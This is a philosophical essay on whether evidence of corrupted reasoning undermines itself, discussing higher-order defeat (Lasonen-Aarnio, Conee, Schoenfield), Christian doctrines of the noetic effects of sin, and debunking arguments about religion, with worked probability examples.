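All this assumes that evidence of bad reasoning always weakens the justification for the beliefs that the reasoning produced. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that nobody can hold this view without exceptions. One of her examples is a mountaineer who has checked her anchor and rope several times and then learns that she may be suffering from hypoxia. Suppose that she in fact reasoned perfectly, using rules such as inferring q from p and "if p, then q". Those rules are valid at any altitude, so she ought to believe their conclusions. But if the evidence of hypoxia removes her justification, she also ought to give up those conclusions. Lasonen-Aarnio considers three ways out:

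- **A master rule.** Perhaps there is only one correct rule, which specifies the right response to every situation, including every kind of warning. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines that you look up your present situation on a chart of the master rule, and a trustworthy oracle tells you that what the chart recommends there is wrong. If every warning counts, this one does too, so the chart needs a further exception. A rule with all the necessary exceptions would probably be too complicated for anyone to state or follow.
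- **A genuine dilemma.** Perhaps the mountaineer is irrational whatever she does. But then it is hard to explain why she should suspend judgement rather than go on believing, which is what people who take such warnings seriously want to say.
- **A ranking.** Perhaps the rule about heeding warnings outranks the rules of logic. But someone might get evidence that this ranking is wrong, and she would need a higher ranking to deal with that. Either the rankings go on for ever or they end in something like the master rule.

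Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can sometimes be rational even though the person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. She still thinks people who ignore such evidence deserve criticism, because ignoring it is a bad habit for anyone who wants to find the truth. Titelbaum defends a related limit, which he calls the Fixed Point Thesis. On this view, mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves mistakes of rationality, so nobody can be misled into them and remain fully rational.

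If evidence that our reasoning is unreliable cannot always defeat our justification for trusting it, a debunker of human reasoning may be entitled to go on trusting her own argument. But her targets may then also be entitled to go on trusting their reasoning after hearing her evidence against it.

### Conee's reply

In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee (2021) defends the view that evidence of bad reasoning can defeat any belief. He points out that a theory of what makes beliefs justified need not be something people can follow, just as a theory of what knowledge is need not help anyone acquire it, so complexity is no objection to such a theory.

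Conee thinks that the argument about the oracle makes an unjustified assumption. Suppose you are justified in believing that it will rain, and the oracle then denies that you are. This denial is new evidence, and once you have it, you should withhold judgement. The oracle has therefore contradicted something that the master rule no longer implies. Conee compares this to a theory that correctly identifies a simple proposition you are not considering. If someone wrote the proposition on a board, you would start considering it, but this wouldn't show that the theory was ever wrong about you.

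A second argument comes from a footnote in Lasonen-Aarnio's paper. She imagines evidence that you are almost certain to make a cognitive error whatever attitude you take, and suggests that there is no rational response to it. Conee develops this into several cases about a fairly reliable forecast of rain:

- You learn that a drug makes any attitude you take towards the forecast almost certainly unjustified. Conee thinks you should go on expecting rain, because the news counts equally against every attitude and doesn't suggest what might be wrong with the forecast.
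- You learn that you are especially likely to be unjustified if you believe in the rain. The forecast then loses its force, and you should withhold judgement.
- You learn that you are almost certainly unjustified whether you believe in the rain or withhold judgement. Conee thinks you should still withhold.

The last verdict rests on what Conee means by withholding judgement, which is only considering a claim without believing or disbelieving it. Belief needs support, which evidence can take away. But you can be right to withhold judgement just because you lack good enough reason to believe or disbelieve, so there is no support for further evidence to take away. Conee admits that the result is strange, since you may be justified in believing that you are wrong to withhold judgement about the rain and still be right to withhold it.

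Conee's view, unlike bracketing, gives an answer for a person who has lost her reasons for trusting any of her reasoning. She needn't calculate how confident to be, because she can simply stop judging. The view is also partly in line with Lasonen-Aarnio's, since it makes withholding judgement an exception to defeat.

Conee's verdict on the indiscriminate drug is less useful to someone who accepts a debunking theory. In a note he extends it to a drug that makes you unlikely to form a justified attitude to anything. He says that most of your attitudes should stay as they were, because such news is mysterious. Theories of corrupted reasoning usually aren't, because they explain what damaged our reasoning and how the damage misleads us. The more convincing the explanation is, the more the theory resembles the warning about hypoxia rather than Conee's drug.

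### Abandon the belief or stick to one's guns

Even for a single calculation, the advice to become less confident conflicts with the usual way of updating probabilities. Christensen illustrates this with a scientist who will see the result of an experiment on Monday. On Sunday she thinks that a certain result would make her hypothesis very probable, even if someone drugged her coffee on Monday morning, since the drug has nothing to do with the hypothesis. On Monday she gets that result and learns that her coffee was drugged. If she follows Sunday's probabilities, she should be confident of the hypothesis, but if she heeds the warning that the drug may have impaired her reasoning, she shouldn't be.

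A faulty instrument causes no such conflict. If she had learned on Monday that a power surge had disrupted her equipment, her earlier probabilities would already have allowed for it, because she knew on Sunday that readings from disrupted equipment are weak evidence.

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, traces the conflict to two incompatible pictures of where our opinions about evidence come from. In the usual probabilistic picture, a thinker already has a view about what every possible result would support before any results come in. She doesn't get this view from her reasoning on a particular day, so news about that day's reasoning gives her no reason to change it. People who think the news matters treat her view as a product of that day's reasoning. Schoenfield thinks this second picture is a more honest description of what people do.

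The obvious remedy is to treat one's own reasoning as an instrument. Suppose that an instrument answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability r, whichever answer is true. If you were confident to degree c that the answer was yes, and it reads "yes", your new confidence is

c × r ÷ (c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)).

If r is 0.5, this comes to c, so an instrument that is no better than chance leaves your confidence unchanged. Someone who was 80 per cent confident before using it goes back to 80 per cent, not to 50. If r is 0.9, a person who started at 50 per cent goes up to 90. Suspending judgement because your reasoning is unreliable would then be ordinary updating that cancels the effect of a bad reading.

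Schoenfield argues that we can't treat our reasoning as an instrument for measuring what it is rational to believe, because what it is rational to believe is also the standard for using the instrument. Suppose the scientist's reasoning produces the reading "this result makes it rational to believe the hypothesis". If she treats her reasoning as an instrument, she should believe the hypothesis only because of the result together with the reading, not because of the result alone. If she understands this, she knows that the result alone doesn't make it rational to believe the hypothesis, so she can't sensibly accept the reading.

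Schoenfield sketches a way to keep the instruments by changing what they measure. Before thinking about whether the result supports the hypothesis, the scientist might have no idea, although she would reach a definite answer if she thought carefully. When she does, she revises her quick opinion in light of her considered one, as she might after hearing from an expert. After the warning, she no longer treats her considered opinion as an expert's, and her quick opinion is again that she has no idea. No one here is uncertain about what rationality requires. Schoenfield calls this a rough sketch and offers it as a description of what people like her do, not as a theory of perfect thinkers.

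Philosophers disagree about how common the conflict is. Some have argued that nearly all evidence is partly evidence about evidence, so the usual rules of updating would fail in almost every case. Elmitt (2026) argues that this conclusion comes from confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence.

Schoenfield notes that she doesn't treat every inference as an instrument reading. She needs some reasoning that she simply trusts, because if she treated that reasoning as an instrument too, she would need further reasoning to interpret it.

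### How much corruption a person can believe in

A theory that human reasoning is corrupt can therefore mean several things, and a person can believe some of them about herself but not others. The table assumes yes-or-no questions on which she has no other evidence.

| How often her conclusions are right | Can she coherently believe this? | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | Yes | Be about 90 per cent confident of each |
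| 60 per cent | Yes | Lean only slightly towards each |
| 50 per cent | Yes, if she stops relying on them | Suspend judgement |
| 20 per cent, before she corrects them | Yes | Reverse them, and be about 80 per cent confident of the opposite |
| 20 per cent, after every correction | Not if she keeps them and knows what she believes | Suspend judgement if she can |

If the theory is about a limited subject, such as politics, she can apply the table directly, using her reasoning on other subjects. If it is about all reasoning, and she came to believe it by reasoning, it also applies to her belief in the theory. At 90 per cent this hardly matters. At 60 per cent she can only lean towards the theory. At 50 per cent she should suspend judgement about the theory too, so she no longer believes the theory that made her suspend judgement about everything else. She can still consider it possible, but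 not established.

The theory that corruption builds up gradually is easier to believe. Suppose each step of an argument has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake, independently of the other steps. The chance of making no mistakes is then about 95 per cent for an argument of five steps, 82 per cent for twenty and 37 per cent for a hundred. Someone with a short argument for this theory can be quite confident of it while distrusting most long arguments, including long arguments for the same theory.

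An outsider can accept that a group's reasoning is unreliable without doubting her own. Suppose a visitor whose reasoning is sound knows of 200 planets. On half of them the inhabitants' reasoning is no better than chance, and on the other half it is right 90 per cent of the time. She asks one inhabitant of each planet whether reasoning there is no better than chance. About 50 inhabitants of the first hundred planets will say yes, and about 10 from the others will say yes by mistake. If an inhabitant says yes, the visitor should therefore be about 83 per cent confident that reasoning on that planet is no better than chance. The inhabitant could do the same calculation, but if she accepted the result, she would have to accept that her own reasoning, including that calculation, is probably no better than chance.

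The inhabitant's difficulty doesn't affect how well people on her planet reason. The man who always takes the wrong turning can't coherently believe that a road is the right one while thinking that this belief is almost certainly wrong. His wife can coherently think that his belief is almost certainly wrong, and she may be right. If a theory covers every human being, there may be nobody who can judge from outside as she does, but there could still be creatures who were wrong about most things and could never establish it by reasoning.

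## Corrupted reason in theology and in the debunking of religion

Christian theologians have long taught that human thinking is corrupted, though few have said that all of it is. According to the doctrine of the Fall, the first human sin damaged human nature, and everyone since has inherited the damage, which theologians call original sin. They call the damage to human understanding the noetic effects of sin. A person who believes in these effects has a debunking theory about her own mind. Whether the theory undermines itself depends on how much of her mind she thinks sin has damaged.

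### Which parts of the mind sin damages

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica*, distinguishes three good things in human nature. The first sin destroyed one of them, original justice, a gift from God that kept reason subject to him and the desires subject to reason. Sin also weakens the second, our natural inclination to virtue, but it does not diminish the third, the powers of the soul, which include reason. Aquinas adds that sin could never take away a person's rationality, because a creature without reason couldn't sin. He compares sins to clouds, which can keep more and more light from a transparent object without making it less transparent.

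Haines argues in *Thomas Aquinas on Total Depravity and the Noetic Effects of Sin* that, for Aquinas, both the will and the intellect fell, contrary to some Protestant writers, who have concluded that only the will did. Aquinas thinks the will directs the intellect, so a corrupt will can lead the intellect to ignore some truths and take pleasure in errors. In *Whether Weakness, Ignorance, Malice, and Desire are Rightly Named as the Wounds*, he counts ignorance as one of the wounds of human nature and says sin darkens reason "especially in practical matters". But in *Whether without grace man can know any truth*, he says the natural light of the understanding is enough for truths we can reach through the senses, and that higher truths need a further light, which God gives by grace.

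The sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin argues in *Institutes of the Christian Religion* that original sin damaged human reason but did not destroy it. He writes that sin reaches every part of the soul and that our nature is completely empty of goodness. But he also says that reason "could not be completely wiped out", and that denying the understanding all perception contradicts both scripture and common experience. He thinks people still do fairly well at earthly things, such as government, household management, crafts and the liberal arts, but much worse at heavenly things, which are the knowledge of God and his will, and the rule by which they ought to live.

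Abraham Kuyper, a theologian who became prime minister of the Netherlands, thought that regeneration, the spiritual rebirth of a Christian, creates two kinds of people and therefore two kinds of science (Moroney 1999, *How Sin Affects Scholarship*). He expected Christians and non-Christians to disagree about theology, philosophy, history and the other humanities. He made exceptions for pure observation and pure logic, where he thought God's common grace, which benefits believers and unbelievers alike, restrains the effects of sin. He also used common grace to explain why the unconverted world, as he admitted in a passage quoted in Klapwijk's *Antithesis and Common Grace*, "exceeds our expectations" if one judges it by the doctrine of human depravity.

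Moroney thinks Kuyper exempted too much. People often see what they expect or want to see, and psychologists have collected much evidence that people regularly reason badly in ways that flatter them. Moroney prefers the graded view of the Swiss theologian Emil Brunner, who thought sin does no damage in formal logic, very little in the natural sciences, more in the humanities, more again in ethics, and most in theology. Moroney adds that the damage also depends on the person thinking, including her spiritual maturity and the communities she belongs to.

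Plantinga's version is close to Brunner's. In *The Basic Consequences*, Plantinga says that without sin, God's presence would be as obvious to everyone as the existence of other minds. God gave people a natural sense of him, the *sensus divinitatis*, but sin has damaged it and makes people resist what is left. Sin also leads people to overrate themselves, look down on groups they dislike and suspect others of plotting against them. Sin does much less harm to our knowledge of nature. Plantinga adds that one of the ravages of sin is "my very failure to note those ravages".

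### What the doctrine uses and what it attacks

Suppose someone comes to believe in the noetic effects of sin by reading Calvin and checking his claims against the Bible and her own experience. The table lists each thing she relies on and whether the doctrine gives her a reason to distrust it.

| What she relies on | If sin has ruined all thinking | If sin has mainly damaged knowledge of God and people |
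|---|---|---|
| Reading and understanding the texts | Overlap | Little or none |
| Drawing conclusions from them | Overlap | Little or none |
| Noticing how often people deceive themselves | Overlap | Some |
| Recognising that the Bible comes from God and that she has sinned against him | Overlap | Overlap |

Aquinas, Calvin, Kuyper and Plantinga all hold versions of the view in the last column. This view leaves a believer's eyesight and most of her logic intact, which removes most of the overlap between the reasoning that would be corrupted and the reasoning behind the doctrine. But the doctrine is about God and about her, and if it is true, she is least reliable on these subjects.

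According to the philosopher Merold Westphal's "Law of Inverse Rationality", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021), the more a subject matters to our lives, the more our sinful desires distort our thinking about it. Few subjects matter more to a person than whether sin has distorted her thinking, so if the law is true, she has reason to distrust her opinion of the law. It could still be true, but its defenders need support for it from subjects that matter less.

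### Sally reads Calvin

Rutledge (2018), in *Original Sin, the Fall, & Epistemic Self-Trust*, deliberately considers the worst case, in which sin has made the intellect unreliable about everything. Rutledge grants that this is not the most charitable reading of Calvin. In his example, Sally has always considered herself generally trustworthy, though not infallible. She reads Calvin's *Institutes* and comes to believe that sin may well have made her thinking unreliable. Then she notices that she acquired this reason for distrusting her thinking by trusting it. Nobody else can decide for her which reason is stronger, so she tries to work it out by the following argument:

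1. If Calvin's understanding of original sin is correct, my thinking is not trustworthy.
2. Calvin's understanding of original sin is correct.
3. So my thinking is not trustworthy.

Rutledge argues that if Sally can rationally endorse this reasoning, her thinking is trustworthy, at least in following this argument. But according to the argument it is not trustworthy, so she contradicts herself. If she can't endorse the reasoning, she has no reason to believe its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. Rutledge concludes that no argument of this kind can rationally lead her to distrust herself, and that her best option is to go on trusting herself.

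In the first half of the dilemma, Sally contradicts herself only if "not trustworthy" means that none of her thinking deserves any trust. A person whose thinking is generally poor can still get a three-line argument right. The second half is sound, but it shows only that this argument can't justify her in distrusting herself. She might suspend judgement about her own reliability instead of trusting her thinking.

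To conclude that Sally may trust herself, Rutledge also needs his earlier point that she began with an unreflective reason to think herself reliable. If reading Calvin has given her no reason for doubt, she may still trust herself, provided she was entitled to before. Rutledge argues only that the doctrine of the Fall gives her no reason to distrust herself, and allows that something else might.

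Reading Calvin might still have given Sally some evidence, because she can treat her new conviction as a possible symptom of a ruined mind. It is hard to say whether a sound mind or a ruined one would be more likely to form it. A sound mind should be less inclined to accept a false doctrine about itself, but if the doctrine is true, ruined minds are proud and tend not to notice their ruin. If Calvin would convince 10 in 100 readers of either kind, her conviction is no evidence about which kind she is. If he would convince 20 in 100 of the ruined and 10 in 100 of the sound, and she began 10 per cent confident that her mind was ruined, she should now be about 18 per cent confident. Rutledge allows for this sort of adjustment, since he says that Sally may lower her estimate of her own reliability without giving up all trust in herself.

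Rutledge also argues that if Sally may trust herself in the worst case, she may presumably do so in any better case. This doesn't follow. The worst-case argument fails because it casts doubt on every one of its own steps. A doctrine that only her moral and religious judgement is corrupted doesn't have this fault, because she can still use her logic to draw the conclusion. She is then more like Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, listening to the ground controller than like Aisha doing her own subtraction. The weak point of this milder argument is its second premise, that Calvin is right, because that is a religious judgement. If she has grounds for the premise that don't depend on her own moral or religious judgement, she can't dismiss the doctrine as self-undermining.

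### Knowing it by revelation

Most Christians would say that they do have such grounds, because God has revealed the doctrine. Calvin compares scripture to spectacles. People see God clearly only with its help, just as an old man with weak eyes can hardly read a book without his spectacles. The comparison suits Calvin's view that sin has left the understanding weak but not useless, since spectacles don't help a man who is completely blind. Someone who thought sin had ruined all thinking could not give this answer, because she would have no sound faculty left for reading the revelation.

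Even on Calvin's view, a person has to recognise that scripture comes from God. His chapter headings, as listed in the Bierton Particular Baptists edition, suggest two ways of doing so. According to one, the testimony of the Spirit is necessary to give scripture its full authority, and it is impious to make its credibility depend on the judgement of the Church. According to the next, scripture's credibility is sufficiently proved as far as natural reason allows.

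If a believer uses natural reason to recognise the Bible as God's word, for instance by weighing the historical evidence for events in it, then she has to trust reason that far. This isn't circular as long as she thinks such reasoning is still reliable despite sin. But it is odd to trust damaged reason to judge whether God wrote a book and then distrust it on every question about God that the book answers.

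According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on sin, Plantinga thinks that the Holy Spirit repairs the *sensus divinitatis*, the faculty that sin damaged, so that it produces knowledge again. Westphal worries that we can't be sure this sense is working properly if sin distorts it. The theologian William Abraham replies that if it were not repaired at all, it is hard to see how we could know anything important about God or ourselves.

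Abraham's reply is right but incomplete. A woman who has recovered from delirium can know that she was delirious, even though she knows it with the mind that was ill. In the same way, a person can consistently believe that sin corrupted her thinking and that grace has repaired it enough for her to see this. The doctrine of total corruption is unstable by itself, but adding the doctrine of repair makes it stable. However, people who are still delirious sometimes think they have recovered. If a believer's only evidence of the repair comes from the faculty that was supposedly repaired, she cannot tell whether it has been repaired or is still damaged and giving her false confidence. People in other religions can also claim that God has repaired their thinking.

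The doctrine also predicts that outsiders won't be able to confirm any of this. According to Reformed Forum's *Sections 14-20*, which summarises Calvin's argument, the human intellect before regeneration is "altogether unable to comprehend" things relating to regeneration. Unbelievers would fail to accept the doctrine whether it was true or false, so their failure is no evidence either way.

### Correction from other people

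Few believers claim that grace has repaired their minds completely. Kuyper, in the *Encyclopedia of sacred theology*, writes that a period of transition and conflict must come before regeneration is complete. Moroney complains that Brunner never considers how sin distorts Christians' own thinking, an omission that tempts them to use the doctrine only against others.

Moroney quotes the philosopher George Mavrodes on a related difficulty. Mavrodes readily thinks of the idea that sin warps thinking when he considers other people's absurd theories, but he doesn't know how to apply it to his own. To find out which parts of his philosophy sin has warped, he would need an undamaged faculty and a way to recognise it. Without such a faculty, his thoughts about the effects of sin are as likely to be warped as his other thoughts, so he can't improve his thinking by considering these effects.

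Moroney agrees that no faculty has escaped damage, but replies that people can identify some of their distortions through self-criticism and through listening to others. This requires only that people's faults differ, not that any faculty be undamaged. A man's pride leads him to overrate his own book, but doesn't lead his rivals to do so. If three colleagues each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a self-serving mistake in the man's argument, independently of one another, the chance that at least one notices it is about 94 per cent, even though none is very reliable.

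The calculation fails if the colleagues share the fault. Moroney's examples are Nazi Germany and the Ku Klux Klan, where the sins of a community distorted the thinking of its members, so asking three Klan members about race is no better than asking one. He therefore recommends testing one's views against those of people with different experiences and interests, including the oppressed. If a Christian wants to know whether her community has distorted her beliefs about God, some of her most useful critics will be outside the church. But Kuyper's division of humanity makes it hard for her to learn from these critics, because he expects unbelievers to be wrong on the subjects where she needs them. If she discounts all their objections for this reason, the doctrine of sin makes her more confident in her opinions, when a theory about her own errors should make her less confident.

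### Moral objections to scripture

This problem comes up in arguments about the Bible. In some passages of the Hebrew scriptures God commands the killing of whole peoples. Philosophers and theologians who find this morally impossible sometimes conclude that the passages don't mean what they seem to mean, or that God gave no such command. Rutledge reports that people have told him more than once that he can't rely on his moral intuitions here, because sin has corrupted them.

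The reply also applies to the person who makes it. She has judged that the passage comes from God and that its obvious reading is right, and these are judgements about what Calvin calls heavenly things. If sin is a reason to set aside the intuition that killing children is wrong, it is also a reason to set aside her confidence in her reading, unless she can show that sin has damaged the intuition more.

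Aquinas gives her some support, since he thinks sin darkens reason most in practical matters. Calvin gives her less. He classes the rule for living among heavenly things, but says the mind sometimes understands it better than it does the others. He argues from Paul that God has written the moral law on people's hearts, so that they know enough to have no excuse when they break it. A conscience too damaged to know that massacre is wrong would hardly serve this purpose.

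The direction in which sin distorts judgement also matters. In Plantinga's account, sin makes people think that groups they dislike are worth less than themselves, which should make them more inclined to approve of a massacre of foreigners. The objector's intuition goes against this tendency, so the doctrine gives little reason to suspect it. A defender of the obvious reading could answer that people also enjoy sitting in judgement on God, and that pride explains the objection. Both explanations are possible, but someone who chooses between them because she wants to defend the passage is selecting evidence to fit her conclusion.

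Rutledge concludes that no doctrine of the Fall can make moral intuitions irrelevant to the reading of scripture. He admits that a person may choose to defer to scripture over her intuitions, but says that she still trusts herself in making this choice. That is true, but the trust she needs is quite limited. A patient who follows her doctor's advice trusts her own judgement about which doctor to follow, and she may be right to have no confidence in her own diagnosis. To defend the intuitions, one has to show that they deserve trust on this subject, not just that everybody has to trust herself about something.

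### Freud and the rustling grass

Unbelievers have, in turn, made debunking arguments against religion. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud argued that adults feel helpless against nature and death, much as children do, and believe in a divine father because they want his protection. He called such a belief an illusion, meaning that a wish had produced it, not that it must be false. A girl who expects to marry a prince, for example, may turn out to be right.

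The psychologist Justin Barrett, developing an idea of the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, proposed that people are too quick to detect agents, meaning beings that act on purpose. It is safer to treat a rustle in the grass as a possible predator, since a false alarm does little harm. The same tendency may lead people to see someone's purpose behind a storm or an illness, and so prepare them to believe in spirits and gods. Barrett, a Christian, doesn't think this explanation refutes belief in God.

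Freud's explanation relies on observing patients and believers and reasoning about causes, and it attacks beliefs that wishes produce. It therefore undermines itself only if wishes also produced Freud's theory. Some believers suspect that they did. Plantinga suggests that a person who wants to live in a way that God disapproves of may be inclined to think of God as an impersonal abstraction. King, in *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence*, mentions the possibility that some atheists have a problem with divine authority. If wishes discredit belief, they can discredit unbelief too, so neither side can win by pointing to the other's motives. Each has to offer reasons that would persuade someone who didn't care what the answer was.

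The explanation from agent detection overlaps more obviously with the thinking behind it. A psychologist uses her ability to detect agents to recognise her colleagues and the people who take part in her experiments. If she says that this human ability can't be trusted, she casts doubt on her belief that anybody took part. But she needs only the weaker premise that it is unreliable when the signs are ambiguous and nobody can check. Suppose a thousand rustles include ten tigers, and people raise the alarm at all ten and at 190 gusts of wind. Only 5 per cent of the alarms are right, but anyone who looks behind the bush can tell which ones. Nobody can check in the same way whether a god is behind a storm. So the psychologist can trust her belief that her colleagues exist and still doubt that spirits do.

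The 5 per cent depends on how many tigers there are. If she says that alarms about gods are nearly always false, she has assumed that there are few gods or none, which is what the believer denies. A better argument for her is that people would sense agents behind storms whether or not any gods existed, so sensing one is very little evidence for a god. This is an undercutting defeater, and it affects only people with no other grounds for their belief. A believer can reply that God gave people this tendency so that they would become aware of him. That may be true, but the psychology gives her no reason to think so, since the need to avoid tigers explains the tendency equally well.

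### Whether science would go the same way

Believers often reply that this kind of argument would debunk science too. Scientists' minds have the same origin as everyone else's, and scientists also have wishes, such as becoming famous. Plantinga makes a similar charge on a larger scale in his argument against naturalism. Freud himself asked whether our trust in observation and reasoning might be another illusion. He answered that our minds developed in the attempt to explore the world, and that science corrects its mistakes.

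The second part of Freud's answer is the better one, because it doesn't depend on a theory about the origin of minds. Chemists want their theories to be true, but other chemists who want those theories to fail can repeat the experiments. Wishes influence which theories scientists propose more than which ones survive. Religious beliefs face tests too, but those tests have not brought different religions into agreement.

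Christians who accept Brunner's or Plantinga's account of sin can't also claim that religious belief and anatomy are equally open to suspicion. On these accounts, sin does the least harm to our knowledge of nature and the most to our knowledge of God. Brunner thought that nobody could tell from an anatomist's scientific work whether he was a believer.

However, the unbeliever's reply is a better defense of anatomy than of the psychology of religion. Experiments can show that people are quick to detect agents, but it is much harder to test whether this is how religions began, since nobody recorded it. The believer also has her own reason to distrust this research, because Moroney expects sin to interfere most with psychologists when they study the function of worship or the significance of belief in God. So the psychologist can explain why the believer believes, and the believer can explain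 why the psychologist doesn't accept her reasons, but each explanation is plausible mainly to people who already agree with the person giving it.

### Putting a number on religious doubt

King's broader argument against religious belief doesn't depend on any one account of its origin. Most of the world's religions contradict one another, so most religious people have some false beliefs. The evidence is hard to assess, intelligent people disagree about how strong it is, and each person has seen only a small part of it. Many people would have had a different religion if they had been born in Baghdad instead of Boston. King compares a believer who learns these things to a patient who feels well until the doctor tells the six people in the waiting room that five of them will soon die. The patient should worry even though she doesn't know which five.

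One objection is that the same facts would undermine beliefs about ethics, politics, science and most of philosophy. King replies that it is not absurd to think that people who know these facts should give up their beliefs on controversial subjects. Another objection is that the argument defeats itself, because a sceptic about religion may also have misjudged the evidence and would have thought differently if born elsewhere. King leaves open whether this objection succeeds, but points out that even if it does, it doesn't explain how a believer's own beliefs can remain rational once she knows these facts. Sally is in the same position after her argument for distrust has failed, since its failure is no evidence that her thinking is sound.

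King thinks it is more useful to ask how likely all this confusion would be if God existed and how likely if he did not. Suppose that a believer starts out 0.9 confident that God exists, and that the confusion has a probability of 0.5 if he doesn't. If it has a probability of only 0.05 if he does, her new confidence should be

0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

Her confidence stays at 0.9 if the confusion is as likely with God as without him, but falls to about 0.15 if its probability with God is 0.01. The result depends on whether a good God would leave his existence so unclear. Some philosophers think he would make it plain to everyone who sincerely looked. Others think he might have reasons to stay hidden, such as not wanting to force people into a relationship with him.

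The doctrine of the noetic effects of sin offers a further answer, because a damaged sense of God would produce confusion even if God had made himself plain. But the doctrine may be false even if God exists, so a believer can't just assume it is true in the calculation. Suppose she thinks that, if God exists, the doctrine has a 0.3 chance of being true, and confusion has a probability of 0.5 if the doctrine is true and 0.05 if it is false. The probability of the confusion, given that God exists, is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, and her confidence in God falls from 0.9 to about 0.77 instead of 0.47. The confusion also raises her confidence in the doctrine, given that God exists, from 0.3 to about 0.81. But she needs grounds for the 0.3 that don't come from her wish to keep her confidence in God, or Freud's explanation applies to her.

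## What someone who accepts the debunking theory can say

Suppose that Ruth, a psychologist, concludes from her research that people weigh evidence badly. She reached this conclusion by weighing evidence, and she has no reason to think she does it better than the people she studied. Narrowing the theory to one field, such as political opinion, might exempt her own reasoning, but suppose she can't do that. She also can't treat the theory as almost impossible, as Carroll does with universes full of Boltzmann brains, because she already accepts it. She still has several replies, which differ in what she has to give up and in how corrupted her thinking can be before they fail.

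### Checking against an answer key

Ruth can check her judgement against something independent of it. Suppose that she answers yes-or-no questions correctly either 90 per cent of the time or half the time, as she would by guessing, and that she thinks the two possibilities equally likely. She answers ten questions about what some evidence shows. A colleague then checks her answers against an answer key, and nine are right. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets exactly nine out of ten about 39 times in 100, while someone guessing does so about once in 100. The result is about forty times as likely if her judgement is good, so she should now be about 97.5 per cent confident that it is.

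The envelope could also have supported her theory. If only five answers had matched, she should have been more than 99 per cent confident that she was no more reliable than a coin toss. Her theory would not have undermined this evidence, because it doesn't cover comparing two lists or doing arithmetic, which is all she would have needed to get it. A debunker who worries that her theory discredits her own grounds for it should look for this kind of evidence first.

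Now suppose there is no envelope, and Ruth checks her answers by going through the questions again. She gets the same ten answers. If her mistakes come from a fixed bias, she was certain to repeat her answers whether her judgement was good or bad, so she should still be 50 per cent confident.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a similar case, invented by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has never tested the fuel gauge in her car, but she believes whatever it reads. Each time she looks at it, she notes both the reading and how full the tank is, which she knows only from the gauge. After many trips she concludes that the gauge is reliable because the two have always matched, but they would have matched even if the needle had been stuck.

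Rechecking is more informative if Ruth's mistakes are random slips. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time then gives the same answer twice to 82 per cent of the questions, while someone answering by coin toss does so for 50 per cent. Ten agreements out of ten are about 140 times as likely if her judgement is good as if she is guessing, so they should make her more than 99 per cent confident that it is good. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* makes the related point that a listener may fairly use a witness's own testimony to judge how reliable he is if there is plenty of it. This is presumably because a careless witness is likely to contradict himself eventually. But if evolution, wishful thinking or sin corrupts people's judgement, it probably pushes them in a consistent direction, and rechecking rarely reveals that.

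### When the theory covers everyone

If Ruth's theory is true of all human beings, it is true of whoever wrote the answers in the envelope. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, illustrates how hard it is to check a faculty that everybody shares without relying on it. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and he wants to know whether your eyes are reliable. He can look for himself or ask somebody else, but they would be using eyes too. A camera doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to look at the photographs, and if a second machine reads the photographs, someone has to read that machine's output. Successful predictions and agreement among observers don't solve it either, because people find out about both by looking and listening. Alston thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are in the same position.

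But Ruth can use a key that depends on human faculties, as long as its mistakes don't coincide with hers. The same is true of Moroney's advice about sin. Suppose the colleague who wrote the key is right only 70 per cent of the time, and his mistakes are unrelated to hers. If nine of her ten answers match the key, her confidence in her judgement should still rise from 50 to about 89 per cent. If he has exactly her biases, however, she will learn nothing from the matches.

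People can sometimes detect a bias even when they all have it. In a well-known illusion, a line with fins that flare outwards at its ends looks longer than an equal line with ordinary arrowheads. Asking more people which line is longer doesn't help, but a ruler does. People read the ruler with the same eyes, but they only have to see whether two marks line up, and the illusion doesn't affect that. Ruth can do something similar by making predictions that can later be checked, such as whether a new drug will lower the death rate, and comparing them with what happens. The comparison takes much less weighing of evidence than the predictions did.

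This method fails if every faculty is corrupt, including those we use to read rulers and count deaths. Even then, the orderliness of experience is evidence against random corruption. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that if our eyes erred at random, they would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. But systematic errors might leave our beliefs consistent.

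### Holding the theory less firmly

Ruth can also accept that her theory counts against itself to some degree, and believe it a little less. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives this reply on behalf of people who distrust philosophical opinions, including the ones that led them to this distrust. Liu (2025) explains this reply in *Meta-Philosophical Skepticism, Self-Defeat and Pragmatic Justification* by distinguishing full defeaters, which require a person to give up a belief, from partial defeaters, which only require her to be less confident of it.

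Someone who accepts a debunking theory can apply it to her own evidence and still believe it, if that evidence was strong enough. Suppose Ruth began with no opinion about her theory, and the evidence seemed to favour it by 100 to 1. Suppose also that, according to the theory, evidence deserves only half the weight people give it. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so halving the weight means taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, and Ruth is still about 91 per cent confident of her theory. If she also began with no opinion on some other claim, and the evidence seemed to favour it by 4 to 1, the odds become 2 to 1 and her confidence in it falls from 80 to 67 per cent. She can keep believing the theory while treating the other claim as not much more than a guess.

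Liu objects that people whose beliefs are under attack can also accept the reduction and keep their beliefs. Liu is right about beliefs with strong support. If the evidence for a moral belief seemed to favour it by 100 to 1, the belief survives as well as Ruth's theory does, so a mild theory only discredits beliefs that were already fairly weakly supported.

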